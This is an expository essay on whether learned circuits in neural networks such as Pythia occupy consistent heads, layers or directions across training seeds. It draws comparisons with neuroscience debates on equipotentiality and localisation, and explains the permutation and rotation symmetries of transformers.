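# Whether Learned Circuits Land in Consistent Places Across Training Runs

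## What it means for two networks to have the same circuit in the same place

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to improve the network's outputs. The weights usually start at random values, so two people who train the same design on the same data begin and end with different weights. Their two models will usually perform about equally well, but they may not do the same work in the same parts of the network. Whether they do is a question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by finding the internal parts responsible. It resembles an older dispute in neuroscience over equipotentiality, the claim that any part of a tissue could take on a given function equally well.

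A training run takes a network from random starting weights to a finished model, and a seed is the number that sets the run's random choices. Much of the evidence on seeds comes from Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, making ten per size with the original. The seeds changed only the starting weights and the make-up of the batches of training text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two outliers among the fifty runs, both at the largest size. Runs agreed less on individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of runs settled at about 0.5, so two equally accurate models can get different questions right.

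### The parts of a transformer

Pythia models are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. In Pythia-70m, this vector has 512 numbers. Each layer in turn reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

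Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which work on each token separately. A neuron computes σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) from the residual stream *x*, where *w* and *b* are learned weights and σ is a fixed function. It then multiplies another learned vector by this value and adds the result to the stream.

Heads in the same layer can do quite different jobs. The smallest Pythia model has six layers with four heads each. In *How a model got its weights*, the cognitive scientist Trott describes two heads in layer 3 that attend from an ambiguous word ("lamb") to the word that settles its meaning ("marinated"), and two that hardly do so. An attention pattern alone does not establish what a head is for, so researchers use ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see what the model loses. When Trott and a co-author ablated the heads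 they suspected of helping to tell word senses apart, the model got worse at the task but did not lose the ability.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable function, and runs of equal ability can have quite different circuits. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They paired prompts with different answers, copied the outputs of chosen heads from one prompt's computation into the other's, and checked whether the model switched to the first prompt's answer. A set of heads counted as carrying the answer if the model switched on more than 90% of pairs. All ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate, but the number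 of heads needed varied. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five.

A one-head circuit and a three-head circuit cannot match head for head, so before comparing their locations, we have to decide which component in one run corresponds to which in the other.

### Four levels of location

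A circuit's location can mean its unit number, its layer, its relative depth, or its direction in activation space. The unit number is the index of a head or neuron within its layer, as in "head 3". The layer is the component's place in the stack, and relative depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. A network often records a property such as "the subject is plural" by adding a particular vector to the residual stream. The direction in activation space is where that vector points in the space of all values the stream could take, regardless of which head produced it.

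An invented example shows how these levels differ. Suppose three models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects, and in each model one head carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position where the verb will go. Runs A and B differ only in seed, while run C is a bigger model.

| Level | Run A (12 layers) | Run B (12 layers) | Run C (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit number | head 3 | head 10 | head 5 |
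| Layer | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Relative depth | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Direction for "plural" | some vector | a vector nearly perpendicular to A's | a longer vector, with no direct comparison to A's |

The circuit is in the same layer in runs A and B, but it uses a different head and direction in each. Its location in run C matches the other two only in relative depth. Two seeds of one architecture have the circuit at the same relative depth exactly when they have it in the same layer, so relative depth matters only when comparing models of different sizes.

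The levels also differ in whether two locations can be close without being the same. Layers are ordered, so a circuit that appears in layer 8 in one run and layer 7 in another has not moved far. Heads within a layer have no such order. As Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is, because the numbering is arbitrary in a standard transformer. The distance between two directions can be measured by the angle between them, but in a space of hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular directions in two runs are therefore what we should expect if the runs share nothing at this level, and are not evidence that training pushed them apart.

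Trained models show similar splits. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the main attention channel for subject–verb agreement ended up in the last eight of 24 layers in all ten seeds. This consistency narrows the channel's location to one third of the network, but not much further.

Training runs can use different directions in activation space and still hold nearly identical information. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers with different seeds to predict a simple random process with four states. In each model's 64-dimensional activations, Schiffman found a three-dimensional subspace that the model needed for the task. Removing it reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only that subspace preserved accuracy. The three subspaces lay at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another, but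 after a linear change of coordinates, the activations within them correlated at about 0.99. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports a similar result for the whole residual stream in nine runs of Pythia-70m, whose coordinates effectively differ by a random rotation.

### The universality hypothesis

Interpretability researchers mostly came to the question of location through the broader question of whether different networks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image-recognition networks of different designs, but they called this evidence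 anecdotal.

Olah and colleagues cared whether universality holds because which research is worth doing depends on it. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it mostly failed, they would have to focus on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer and others have to be learned again.

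*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, common principles govern the solutions, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Their test case was small networks that learn to combine the elements of a finite group, of which the simplest example is addition on a clock. Take a clock with 113 hours. To add *a* and *b*, the network uses a frequency *k*, turns each number into an angle (2π*k*/113 times the number), and scores every candidate answer *c* by

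cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

Because 113 is prime, this score peaks only at the right answer for every whole number *k* from 1 to 56. In principle a network needs only one frequency, and none suits the task better than the others. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on various groups consistently used this general method. But the networks varied across seeds and training settings in which frequencies they used (or, for more complicated groups, which of the corresponding sets of matrices), how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. The researchers took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. The result is clean, but it comes from a toy problem with an unusually large number of interchangeable solutions, so it doesn't show how arbitrary a language model's circuits are.

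Universality concerns what networks learn, which can be consistent across runs even if where they store it is not, and vice versa. Two runs could learn the same frequencies but store them in different neurons, and strong universality would still hold. Or both runs could do clock arithmetic in the same layer but with different frequencies.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four versions of universality, each usually a matter of degree. Functional universality means that networks, or parts of them, produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and algorithmic universality means that they do so by the same steps. Representational universality means that they hold the same information. Implementation universality, the most concrete version, means that individual components, such as a neuron that responds to French text, do the same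 specialised job in each model, but those components need not be in the same place.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for implementation universality by comparing every neuron in one model with every neuron in another, so two neurons could match even if they were in different layers. They varied only the random seed, which they assumed was the smallest change one can make to a model, so the similarity they found would be a rough upper bound for models that differ in larger ways.

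### Trott's five axes

Suppose a researcher reports two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14m, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4, which link "quick" and "brown" to "fox". Trott (2025) invented this finding in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* to ask what a reader should expect after someone retrains the model with another seed. Expecting the same head numbers would be unreasonable, but saying only that "the model has noun phrase heads" leaves out many details that might carry over. Trott proposes five axes along which a circuit in one model might correspond to a circuit in another. He borrows the idea from neuroscientists, who have to generalise about cell types across brains that are never identical.

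Two runs correspond on the functional axis if ablating the noun phrase heads in each produces similar changes in behaviour. They correspond on the developmental axis if the circuit appears at a similar point in training. For example, the noun phrase heads might form in both runs after about 2 billion tokens of text, which is roughly when several known circuits begin to form in language models. The runs correspond on the positional axis if the circuit is in the same place, either in absolute terms (layer 4 every time) or relative to the network's depth (two thirds of the way through the stack).

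The relational axis covers a circuit's connections, and the induction circuit is the standard example. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came next. It combines a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it, with an induction head in a later layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses such heads to extend the claim of universality from features to circuits. A relational claim about noun phrase heads might be that they draw on previous-token heads in every run.

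The remaining axis, the configurational one, is whether heads with a given function occupy the same region of weight space in every run. Trott knows of no study that has checked this, even for induction heads.

Unit number, layer and relative depth are all on the positional axis. A direction in activation space fits better on the configurational axis, because Trott includes the geometry of both weights and activations there. Agreement on one axis does not guarantee agreement on another. Trott reads the literature as showing that induction heads correspond across models in function, timing, connections and relative position. But when Trott measured previous-token heads across Pythia seeds, they agreed much more closely in timing than in position. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also uses this scheme to examine whether the heads that help with ambiguous words arise at similar times and in similar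 places across nine seeds of Pythia-14M.

Trott calls function "probably the only strictly necessary axis" for judging two circuits to be the same. Trott draws on evolutionary biology, where different systems often achieve the same end in different ways. By this standard, a head that links adjectives to nouns is a noun phrase head whether it is in layer 2 or layer 4, and a head that does something else is not, even if its position matches. If two circuits with the same function also match on other axes, appearing at the same point in training and at the same depth, there is more reason to think that a single explanation covers both.

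Taken literally, Trott's claim that functional alignment is necessary for asserting that two circuits implement the same function is close to a tautology. The more substantive claim is that two circuits can be the same without sharing timing, place, connections or geometry. How much this allows them to differ depends on how finely one describes the function.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two use counting to catch duplicates. Sun and Toneva built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. The 600 models do the same thing when judged by inputs and outputs, but their internal representations differ. On a score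 that approaches 1 when two groups of models are internally indistinguishable, different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures.

Few people would call a sorting circuit and a counting circuit the same circuit. So the functional standard works only if "function" includes something about the steps, or at least about what each component contributes, as well as the final answer. Sun and Toneva also cite earlier work showing that the relation between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many, so finding a circuit does not establish which algorithm it carries out.

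Trott seems right, though, to keep position out of the definition. If a circuit had to sit in layer 4 to count as the same circuit, the same circuits would land in the same layers by definition, and there would be nothing to measure. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) contains about the smallest case where position can vary. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, an induction circuit can use any two of the three heads, so the same function has three possible layouts, and each run ends up with one of them or a mixture.

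## What decides where a function sits in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued for two centuries about whether a function has to sit in a particular part of the brain. In the early nineteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall assigned each mental faculty to its own part of the brain. Jean Pierre Flourens removed parts of birds' brains, saw that the birds still flew and pecked, and concluded that the higher faculties belong to the brain as a whole. Later evidence favoured localisation. Paul Broca tied speech to a region of the left frontal lobe in 1861, and other researchers later that century found areas for movement, sight and hearing.

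### Lashley's rats

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, wanted to know which part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) holds a memory. He trained rats to run mazes and destroyed part of each rat's cortex, either before or after the training. The size and position of the damage varied between rats. Rats with more damage were worse at learning and remembering the maze, but the position of the damage seemed to make no difference.

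Lashley drew two principles from his results, which he published in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). According to mass action, damage impairs a complex ability in proportion to how much cortex it destroys. According to equipotentiality, any intact part of the cortex can do what the destroyed parts did. *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) quotes Lashley as seeing signs that the parts are "all equally capable of performing the functions of the whole". He meant the principles for learning and other complex abilities, and accepted that simpler functions such as sensing have their own places.

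Even for mazes, the position of the damage turned out to matter. Ptak and colleagues describe a later reanalysis of some of Lashley's data, in which damage to the parietal cortex impaired the rats regardless of the lesion's size. Mazes are also a poor test of localisation, because a rat can use sight, touch, smell and its memory of past turns. A larger lesion will probably damage more of these abilities, so mass action could appear even if each ability has its own place in the brain.

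People sometimes recover abilities after losing the tissue that supported them. Elimari and Lafargue (2020), in *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind*, report that 93% of patients are free of functional impairment within a year of surgery for a kind of slow-growing brain tumour, though surgeons may remove large areas. After a stroke, which destroys tissue suddenly, over 70% of patients have lasting impairments. Recovery relies on tissue next to the damage, on what remains of the same network, or on new areas that join the network, usually the matching area in the opposite hemisphere. Because recovery doesn't recruit arbitrary healthy tissue, Elimari and Lafargue call equipotentiality an erroneous conclusion to draw from such cases.

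Brain imaging has also found dozens of cortical regions with distinct functions, each in roughly the same place in virtually every healthy adult. The exact positions of language areas vary so much that *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) locates them separately in each person instead of using fixed coordinates. It takes broad zones derived from the brain scans of 220 people and, within each zone, picks the 10% of points that respond most strongly to language in the person being studied. This works because the areas fall within the same zones across people, even though their exact positions differ. Similarly, two training runs might place a function in the same layer but in differently numbered heads.

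### Rerouted vision and the reading area

In healthy brains, we can't tell whether a region's function comes from its own properties or from the signals it receives. Researchers therefore operated on newborn ferrets, diverting nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the primary auditory cortex. They left the cortex itself alone. In the adult ferrets, the auditory cortex responded to visual input. Like the primary visual cortex, it had patches of cells that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, and its internal connections also resembled those of visual cortex.

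In a follow-up experiment, researchers rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still identify lights on the affected side after the researchers destroyed the usual visual relay in the rewired hemisphere. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly lost this ability but could still identify sounds.

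The rewired ferrets are the classic evidence that input can override location in deciding what a brain area does, but they could pass the behavioural test with little vision. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) points out that a ferret can detect a light without using the angle-sensitive patches, so the test did not establish that these patches served any visual purpose. The rewired cortex also supported much cruder vision than normal. The original investigators suggested that the primary sensory areas all process whatever input they get in similar ways. If so, the experiment swapped the input of two areas that were already alike, and it remains open whether the same surgery would work on, say, the prefrontal cortex.

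Writing is only a few thousand years old, so humans have not had time to evolve a brain region for reading. Yet people who can read have a region, called the visual word form area, in about the same place on the underside of the left hemisphere. It responds more to written words than to faces, objects or unfamiliar scripts.

One research group scanned children at age five and again at age eight. Fourteen of them could not read at five, and the patch that later became their word area did not yet respond more to letters than to faces or made-up letters. A nearby area already responded more strongly to faces. The scans could detect a stronger response to letters, since they did so in eight other children who could already read at five.

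For 11 of the 14 non-readers, the group also had scans from age five that trace the bundles of nerve fibres between brain regions. They trained a model to use the connections of each small cube of tissue at five to predict how strongly that cube would respond to words at eight, and tested it each time on a child left out of its training. The predicted and actual maps correlated at about 0.47, compared with 0.26 when the prediction came from the other children's average word map. When half of a child's own scans at eight were used to predict the other half, the correlation was 0.69. The predicted word area was on average about 1.3 millimetres from the real one.

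A child's own early wiring was thus a better guide to the location than the typical position in other children. This is good evidence that wiring constrains location, but a study of 11 children with no intervention can't rule out that something else shaped both the wiring and the later function. The early timing fits the findings of Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, which used scans of babies within a week of birth. Activity in the future word area was already more closely linked to activity in language regions than activity in neighbouring visual areas was. According to *The reading brain*, the position suits reading because the patch receives detailed information from the centre of the visual field and has pathways to the language areas.

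Learning to read may also displace other functions. Ptak and colleagues cite a comparison of people with different levels of literacy. Those who could not read responded to faces about equally in both hemispheres, while those who could read responded more strongly in the right, as if reading had encroached on face areas in the left. The study of children did not find this displacement. The area that would later respond to words had no preference for faces at age five, and its response to faces had not changed by age eight. Reading may compete with faces at the edges of the face area without starting out inside it.

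### Language after early brain damage

In nearly all adults, language sits mainly in the left hemisphere, in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) studied where language develops when a stroke around birth destroys much of this tissue. They tested 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had such a stroke, and 12 of their healthy siblings. In a brain scanner, participants judged sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant". The researchers compared their brain activity during this task with their activity when they heard the same sentences played backwards.

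All 12 siblings processed the sentences mainly in the left hemisphere. Fourteen of the 15 stroke participants processed them mainly in the right, in areas that mirrored the usual ones. The exception had one of the two smallest lesions. Both groups had normal language abilities, even with complex grammar. The strokes varied in size and position, and many seemed to have spared enough tissue in the left hemisphere for part of the language network to develop there, but the whole network usually developed in the right.

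The right-hemisphere areas normally recognise emotion in a speaker's voice. The stroke participants could do this as well as their siblings, and they used the right hemisphere for it too. But sentence processing and emotion recognition overlapped less than one would expect from flipping a sibling's sentence map onto the right side. Newport and colleagues suggest that each function works best with its own territory. This is probably the clearest sign of competition for space in these cases, since two functions that normally occupy separate hemispheres had to share one.

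Young children process sentences in both hemispheres more than adults do, and Newport and colleagues think this is why the right hemisphere can take over language early in life but not later. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists in the Right Hemisphere of the Mature Brain* reports that healthy adults still have weak language activity in the right-hemisphere areas that mirror the left hemisphere's language areas. So the strokes moved language to the opposite hemisphere, but to areas that already played some part in processing it.

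Tuckute and colleagues studied a woman they call EG, who has lacked her left temporal lobe since birth or shortly before, probably because of a stroke. She has an advanced degree, scored 99% on a grammar test, and has a normal-looking language network in her right hemisphere. Her left frontal lobe is intact, so it could in principle have developed the usual frontal language areas. It responded to hard arithmetic, which shows that the tissue was working, but it did not respond to language in either of two sessions three years apart.

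They conclude that frontal language areas need temporal ones in order to develop. This makes sense if the temporal areas mature earlier and pass signals to the frontal lobe through connections within the hemisphere. However, the evidence comes from one person, and her right hemisphere might have suppressed language on the left. Healthy adults show some language response in the frontal lobe of their less dominant hemisphere, so ordinary suppression would not fully explain why she has none on the left.

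A follow-up complicates the idea that a region gets its function from its inputs. Each half of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, connects mainly with the opposite half of the cortex. If the cerebellum inherits its functions through these connections, EG's right cerebellum should have no language areas, because her left cortex has none. *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) found that most of her cerebellar response to language had moved to the left side, but one region on the right still responded selectively to language. The study also included a 14-year-old girl born without a left cerebral hemisphere. The pattern of responses in her right cerebellum correlated at 0.72 with the typical pattern.

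The girl's test compared stories with rest, so some of the response may reflect hearing speech rather than processing language. Other inputs could also have reached both participants' right cerebellum. But the usual connections can't fully explain the results, and a bias in the cerebellar tissue itself could plausibly contribute.

### Whether the blind brain gives its visual cortex a new job

The most disputed evidence comes from people who have been blind from birth. Their occipital cortex, which handles vision in sighted people, responds when they read Braille or listen to speech. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which this area responded more to meaningful words than to meaningless ones, more to complex grammar than to simple, and more to hard mathematics than to easy. Blind people with stronger responses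 also did better on grammar tasks. Similar language tasks do not activate the visual cortex of sighted people.

The neuroscientist Marina Bedny takes such findings as evidence that human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that an area can take on many unrelated functions. On this view, an area's function depends on the input it receives as it develops. Without signals from the eyes, input from language and other high-level networks dominates the visual cortex, which then takes on some of their functions.

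Makin and Krakauer think that neither blindness nor any other known case involves a change this deep. They count a change as reorganisation only if the area receives a new input (or, in motor cortex, has a new output), it performs a computation that the same area does not perform in a typical brain, and the new input and computation matter for behaviour. They argue that most supposed reorganisation strengthens something that was already there.

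If researchers close one of a kitten's eyes for its first few months, most cells in its primary visual cortex end up responding only to the open eye. Most of these cells respond to both eyes in a normal cat, so a change in the strength of existing inputs could explain the result, although textbooks describe it as the open eye taking over the closed eye's territory.

Makin and Krakauer make a similar case about blindness. Researchers can extract some information about sounds from the visual cortex of sighted people, so the sound input that reaches this area in blind people may not be new. Many visual areas seem to keep their specialities in blind people. For example, an area that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel the shape of a hand. Magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made in reading Braille,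 but the effects of such pulses can spread to other areas. Makin and Krakauer also find it suspicious that these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that receives touch from the reading hand.

Experiments on deaf cats give better causal evidence, because researchers can switch off a small area of the brain by cooling it. In one experiment with three cats deafened soon after birth, cooling an area that normally helps to locate sounds left them almost unable to locate objects by sight on the side opposite the cooled area. In hearing cats, the same cooling affected only their ability to locate sounds. The area's input had changed in the deaf cats, but it still helped to locate things. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision, whereas cooling a visual area abolished it in both deaf and hearing cats.

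The hardest case for Makin and Krakauer is language in the visual cortex, because grammar is hard to see as a version of something that area already does. They reply that the experiments have too many confounds to show that the primary visual cortex performs such tasks. Xiao and colleagues accept the three criteria as reasonable for strict reorganisation, but doubt that stronger existing inputs could explain responses that depend on the task or its difficulty. They use "functional reorganization" to mean a change in when an area is active and what it interacts with, without claiming that the area has lost its original computations.

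The connections of the blind brain fit parts of both accounts. Even in people born without eyes, activity in the visual areas is still linked in a pattern that follows the layout of the visual field. But the occipital cortex is also more strongly coupled to language networks, and to the frontal and parietal networks that control attention, in blind people than in sighted people. Occipital responses to speech and mathematics are stronger or more differentiated in people blind from birth than in those who lost their sight as adults, which fits the pluripotent account. However, some specific responses also appear after later blindness.

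Makin and Krakauer seem right that activity alone does not establish a new function. Their second criterion is hard to apply, though, because almost any change can count as a latent ability if the area's original function is described broadly enough. When the deaf cats' area began to locate things by sight, it acquired a new function if its original function was locating sounds, but not if it was locating things in general. Much the same problem made it hard to say when two circuits are the same.

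### Two claims under one name

People tend to mean two things by equipotentiality, and the dispute over blindness is only about the first. Equal capacity means that any piece of cortex could perform any function equally well. Arbitrary placement means that a function can land anywhere, so it will be in different places in different individuals. Equal capacity does not imply arbitrary placement. If the shop units along a street are identical, any of them could hold a café, but the café might still be next to the station in every town.

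In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that every part of the neocortex runs the same basic algorithm, and that parts differ in function because they have different connections. The neocortex, which is responsible for perception, language and other higher functions, looks much the same everywhere. If he was right, each function should still sit in a similar place in everyone, because genes lay down similar connections. The visual cortex would be at the back of the head because signals from the eyes arrive there.

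Tuckute and colleagues describe the two hemispheres as having largely equal potential for language early in life, and the stroke participants did well with only the right one. Language still ends up on the left in almost every healthy adult. Newport and colleagues infer that the hemispheres must differ only slightly at birth. A slight difference is enough to make the placement consistent if it favours the same side in nearly everyone.

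Claims about capacity and claims about placement also need different evidence. Studies of lesions and rerouted nerves test capacity, because they show what tissue can do in unusual conditions. Comparisons of healthy individuals test placement, as do comparisons of artificial networks trained from different seeds. If ten runs all produce a circuit in layer 8, that shows training tends to put it there, but layer 5 might still be able to hold it. To test capacity, a researcher would have to interfere with training, for example by disabling layer 8's heads from the start and checking whether the circuit forms elsewhere.

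### Four constraints and their counterparts in networks

The brain studies suggest four things that could make a function's location consistent across brains: long-range wiring, the order in which parts mature, local bias in the tissue, and competition for space. Each has only a rough counterpart in artificial networks, because brains share a genome and a physical layout, while separate training runs share code and usually data.

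The counterpart of long-range wiring is the architecture, which fixes the components that each component can read from. In a transformer, a head in layer 8 can use what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, but not what later layers will add. This makes layers different from one another. It does nothing to distinguish the heads within a standard layer, which all share the same stream. The future word area had distinctive connections before it had a function, whereas a head acquires distinctive connections only through its weights, which start out random. Wiring could therefore explain why a circuit keeps landing in the same layer, but not why it would keep landing in head 3. (Networks with separate branches or a map-like layout are exceptions.)

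Distance also affects where a function sits in the brain. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (Mallatt and Feinberg, 2021) explains that nerve fibres use energy, so natural selection favours short connections and groups of cells that mostly connect with one another. But a head in layer 20 of a standard transformer can read what layer 2 wrote as easily as what layer 19 wrote, so there is no pressure to keep cooperating heads close together.

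The order in which circuits form during training is the counterpart of the order in which brain areas mature. Motor and sensory networks appear earlier in a child's brain than networks for working memory and attention, and EG's frontal lobe suggests that a late area can depend on an earlier one. Circuits can have similar dependencies, as when an induction head depends on the output of a previous-token head. But a transformer normally has no preset schedule for when each part develops. Training adjusts every layer from the first step, so any order has to come from the data and from what each circuit depends on. Two runs on the same data could easily share that order without sharing locations, much as Trott's previous-token heads did.

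Functions also compete for space in networks, since each layer has a limited number of heads and neurons. Once one head does a job well, learning it in a second head helps less. In a brain, a function that loses its usual place tends to move to a neighbouring area or to the matching area in the other hemisphere, so one can guess where to look for it. Heads in a layer have no neighbours or mirror images, so competition can spread different functions over different heads but can't determine which head gets which function.

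The analogy between brains and networks fails most badly for local bias, which makes brains more alike but training runs less alike. In the cortex, local bias means differences between areas in their cells, gene activity and internal circuits. People inherit similar biases, which push functions towards the same places in almost everyone, as with language and the left hemisphere. The closest counterpart in a network is the starting weights, which may by chance leave one head slightly nearer to a useful function than the others. A new seed draws new starting weights, so the head with the advantage in one run probably won't have it in the next.

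Code can bias all runs in the same way, for instance by giving deeper layers smaller starting weights, but such a rule treats every head in a layer the same. In other respects, two runs have more in common than any two people, since they can have exactly the same architecture and exactly the same training text in the same order. Even so, nothing in the shared code or data makes head 3 a better place for a function than head 10.

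## Why the exact neuron or head is arbitrary, and how a run settles on one

A symmetry is a change to a network's internals that leaves its outputs the same. Swapping two heads in a standard transformer layer is a symmetry, and so is swapping two neurons in a layer. We can see why in a network with just two neurons.

### Swapping neurons and heads

Suppose a network has two inputs and two neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (its bias), replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two contributions. With some made-up weights, the inputs 2 and 1 give:

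| | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 3 | (2 − 1) × 3 = 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 and 1 | −1 | −2 | (4 + 1 − 1) × −2 = −8 |

The output is 3 − 8 = −5. If we swap all the weights and biases of the two neurons, neuron 1 contributes −8 and neuron 2 contributes 3, so the output is still −5. The swap leaves the output unchanged for any other input too, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. The outgoing weights have to move with the incoming ones. If we swapped only the incoming weights and biases, the output would be 4 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 10.

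The argument works for any number of neurons. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write it with a permutation matrix *P*, which reorders a list of numbers. Let *W* and *b* be a layer's incoming weights and biases, and let *V* be its outgoing weights. Reordering the neurons turns these into *PW*, *Pb* and *VP*ᵀ, where *P*ᵀ undoes the reordering. The fixed function σ works on each neuron separately, so it makes no difference whether we reorder before or after applying it:

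*VP*ᵀσ(*PWx* + *Pb*) = *VP*ᵀ*P*σ(*Wx* + *b*) = *V*σ(*Wx* + *b*)

A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! possible orders. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, compared with perhaps 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

Attention heads have the same symmetry. Each head has its own weights that determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. Swapping two heads, along with all their weights, therefore doesn't change the layer's output. Twelve heads can be ordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, and each layer's order is independent of the others. A model with 12 heads in each of 12 layers, like Pythia-160m, has (12!)¹² equivalent arrangements of its heads, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁰⁴.

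So heads within a layer are strictly equipotential, and so are neurons within a layer. Any head can do what another head in its layer does if it is given the same weights. Lashley was wrong to claim equipotentiality for the cortex, but it can be proved for heads and neurons within a layer. The proof doesn't extend to swapping a head with a neuron, because they do different kinds of calculation, or to swapping heads between layers, because they read the residual stream at different stages.

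Equal capacity makes placement arbitrary only in combination with two other facts: every head draws its starting weights from the same distribution, and training treats the heads alike. This means that if we reorder the heads at the start and train on the same data, we get the same finished model with its heads reordered. Plain gradient descent has this property. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that Adam, the most common rule for updating a language model's weights, has it too.

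So for every set of starting weights that puts a function in head 3, an equally likely set puts it in head 10. If a function always occupies one head of a particular 12-head layer, the chance that it has the same head number in two independent runs is one in twelve, the same as if its head were chosen at random each time. Only an architecture or a training rule that treats the heads differently could change this.

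### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream has a larger symmetry than the neurons do. Heads and neurons read the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers, and a weighted sum stays the same if we rotate the stream and the weights together. Suppose the stream contains (3, 4) and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 2), which gives 3 + 8 = 11. A quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), which gives 8 + 3 = 11.

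We can rotate a whole transformer by applying the same rotation to the initial token vectors, to everything each component writes, and to the weights each component reads with. The outputs stay the same, but the direction for "plural" changes. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, relies on this freedom. We can't rotate the neurons' values this way, because σ acts on each neuron separately and would give different results if we mixed the neurons first.

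Normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer, complicates this symmetry. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so this division preserves the symmetry. But RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by its own learned scale, which stretches the vector along particular axes. *QuaRot* (2024), which also rotates language models, first makes the symmetry exact by moving these scales into the neighbouring weights.

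Other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out one direction, (1, 1, …, 1). Subtracting the average removes the part of the vector along this direction, so a rotation that moves the direction changes what LayerNorm removes. This restricts rotations only slightly, since in a stream of 512 numbers we can still freely rotate the other 511 dimensions. *SliceGPT* removes the restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

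Adam breaks the rotation symmetry more seriously. It changes what a rotated model learns next, though not what the model already computes. The gradient lists how the model's loss (its error on the training data) would respond to a change in each weight. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so rotating the model rotates its steps in the same way. Adam instead divides each entry of the step by the recent size of that entry's gradient, so its steps generally don't rotate with the model.

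For example, suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step is then proportional to (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign, because Adam divides each entry by its own size. If the model is rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the first step is proportional to (1, 0), whereas applying the same rotation to the original step gives (1.4, −0.2). The two models therefore stop computing the same function after this step.

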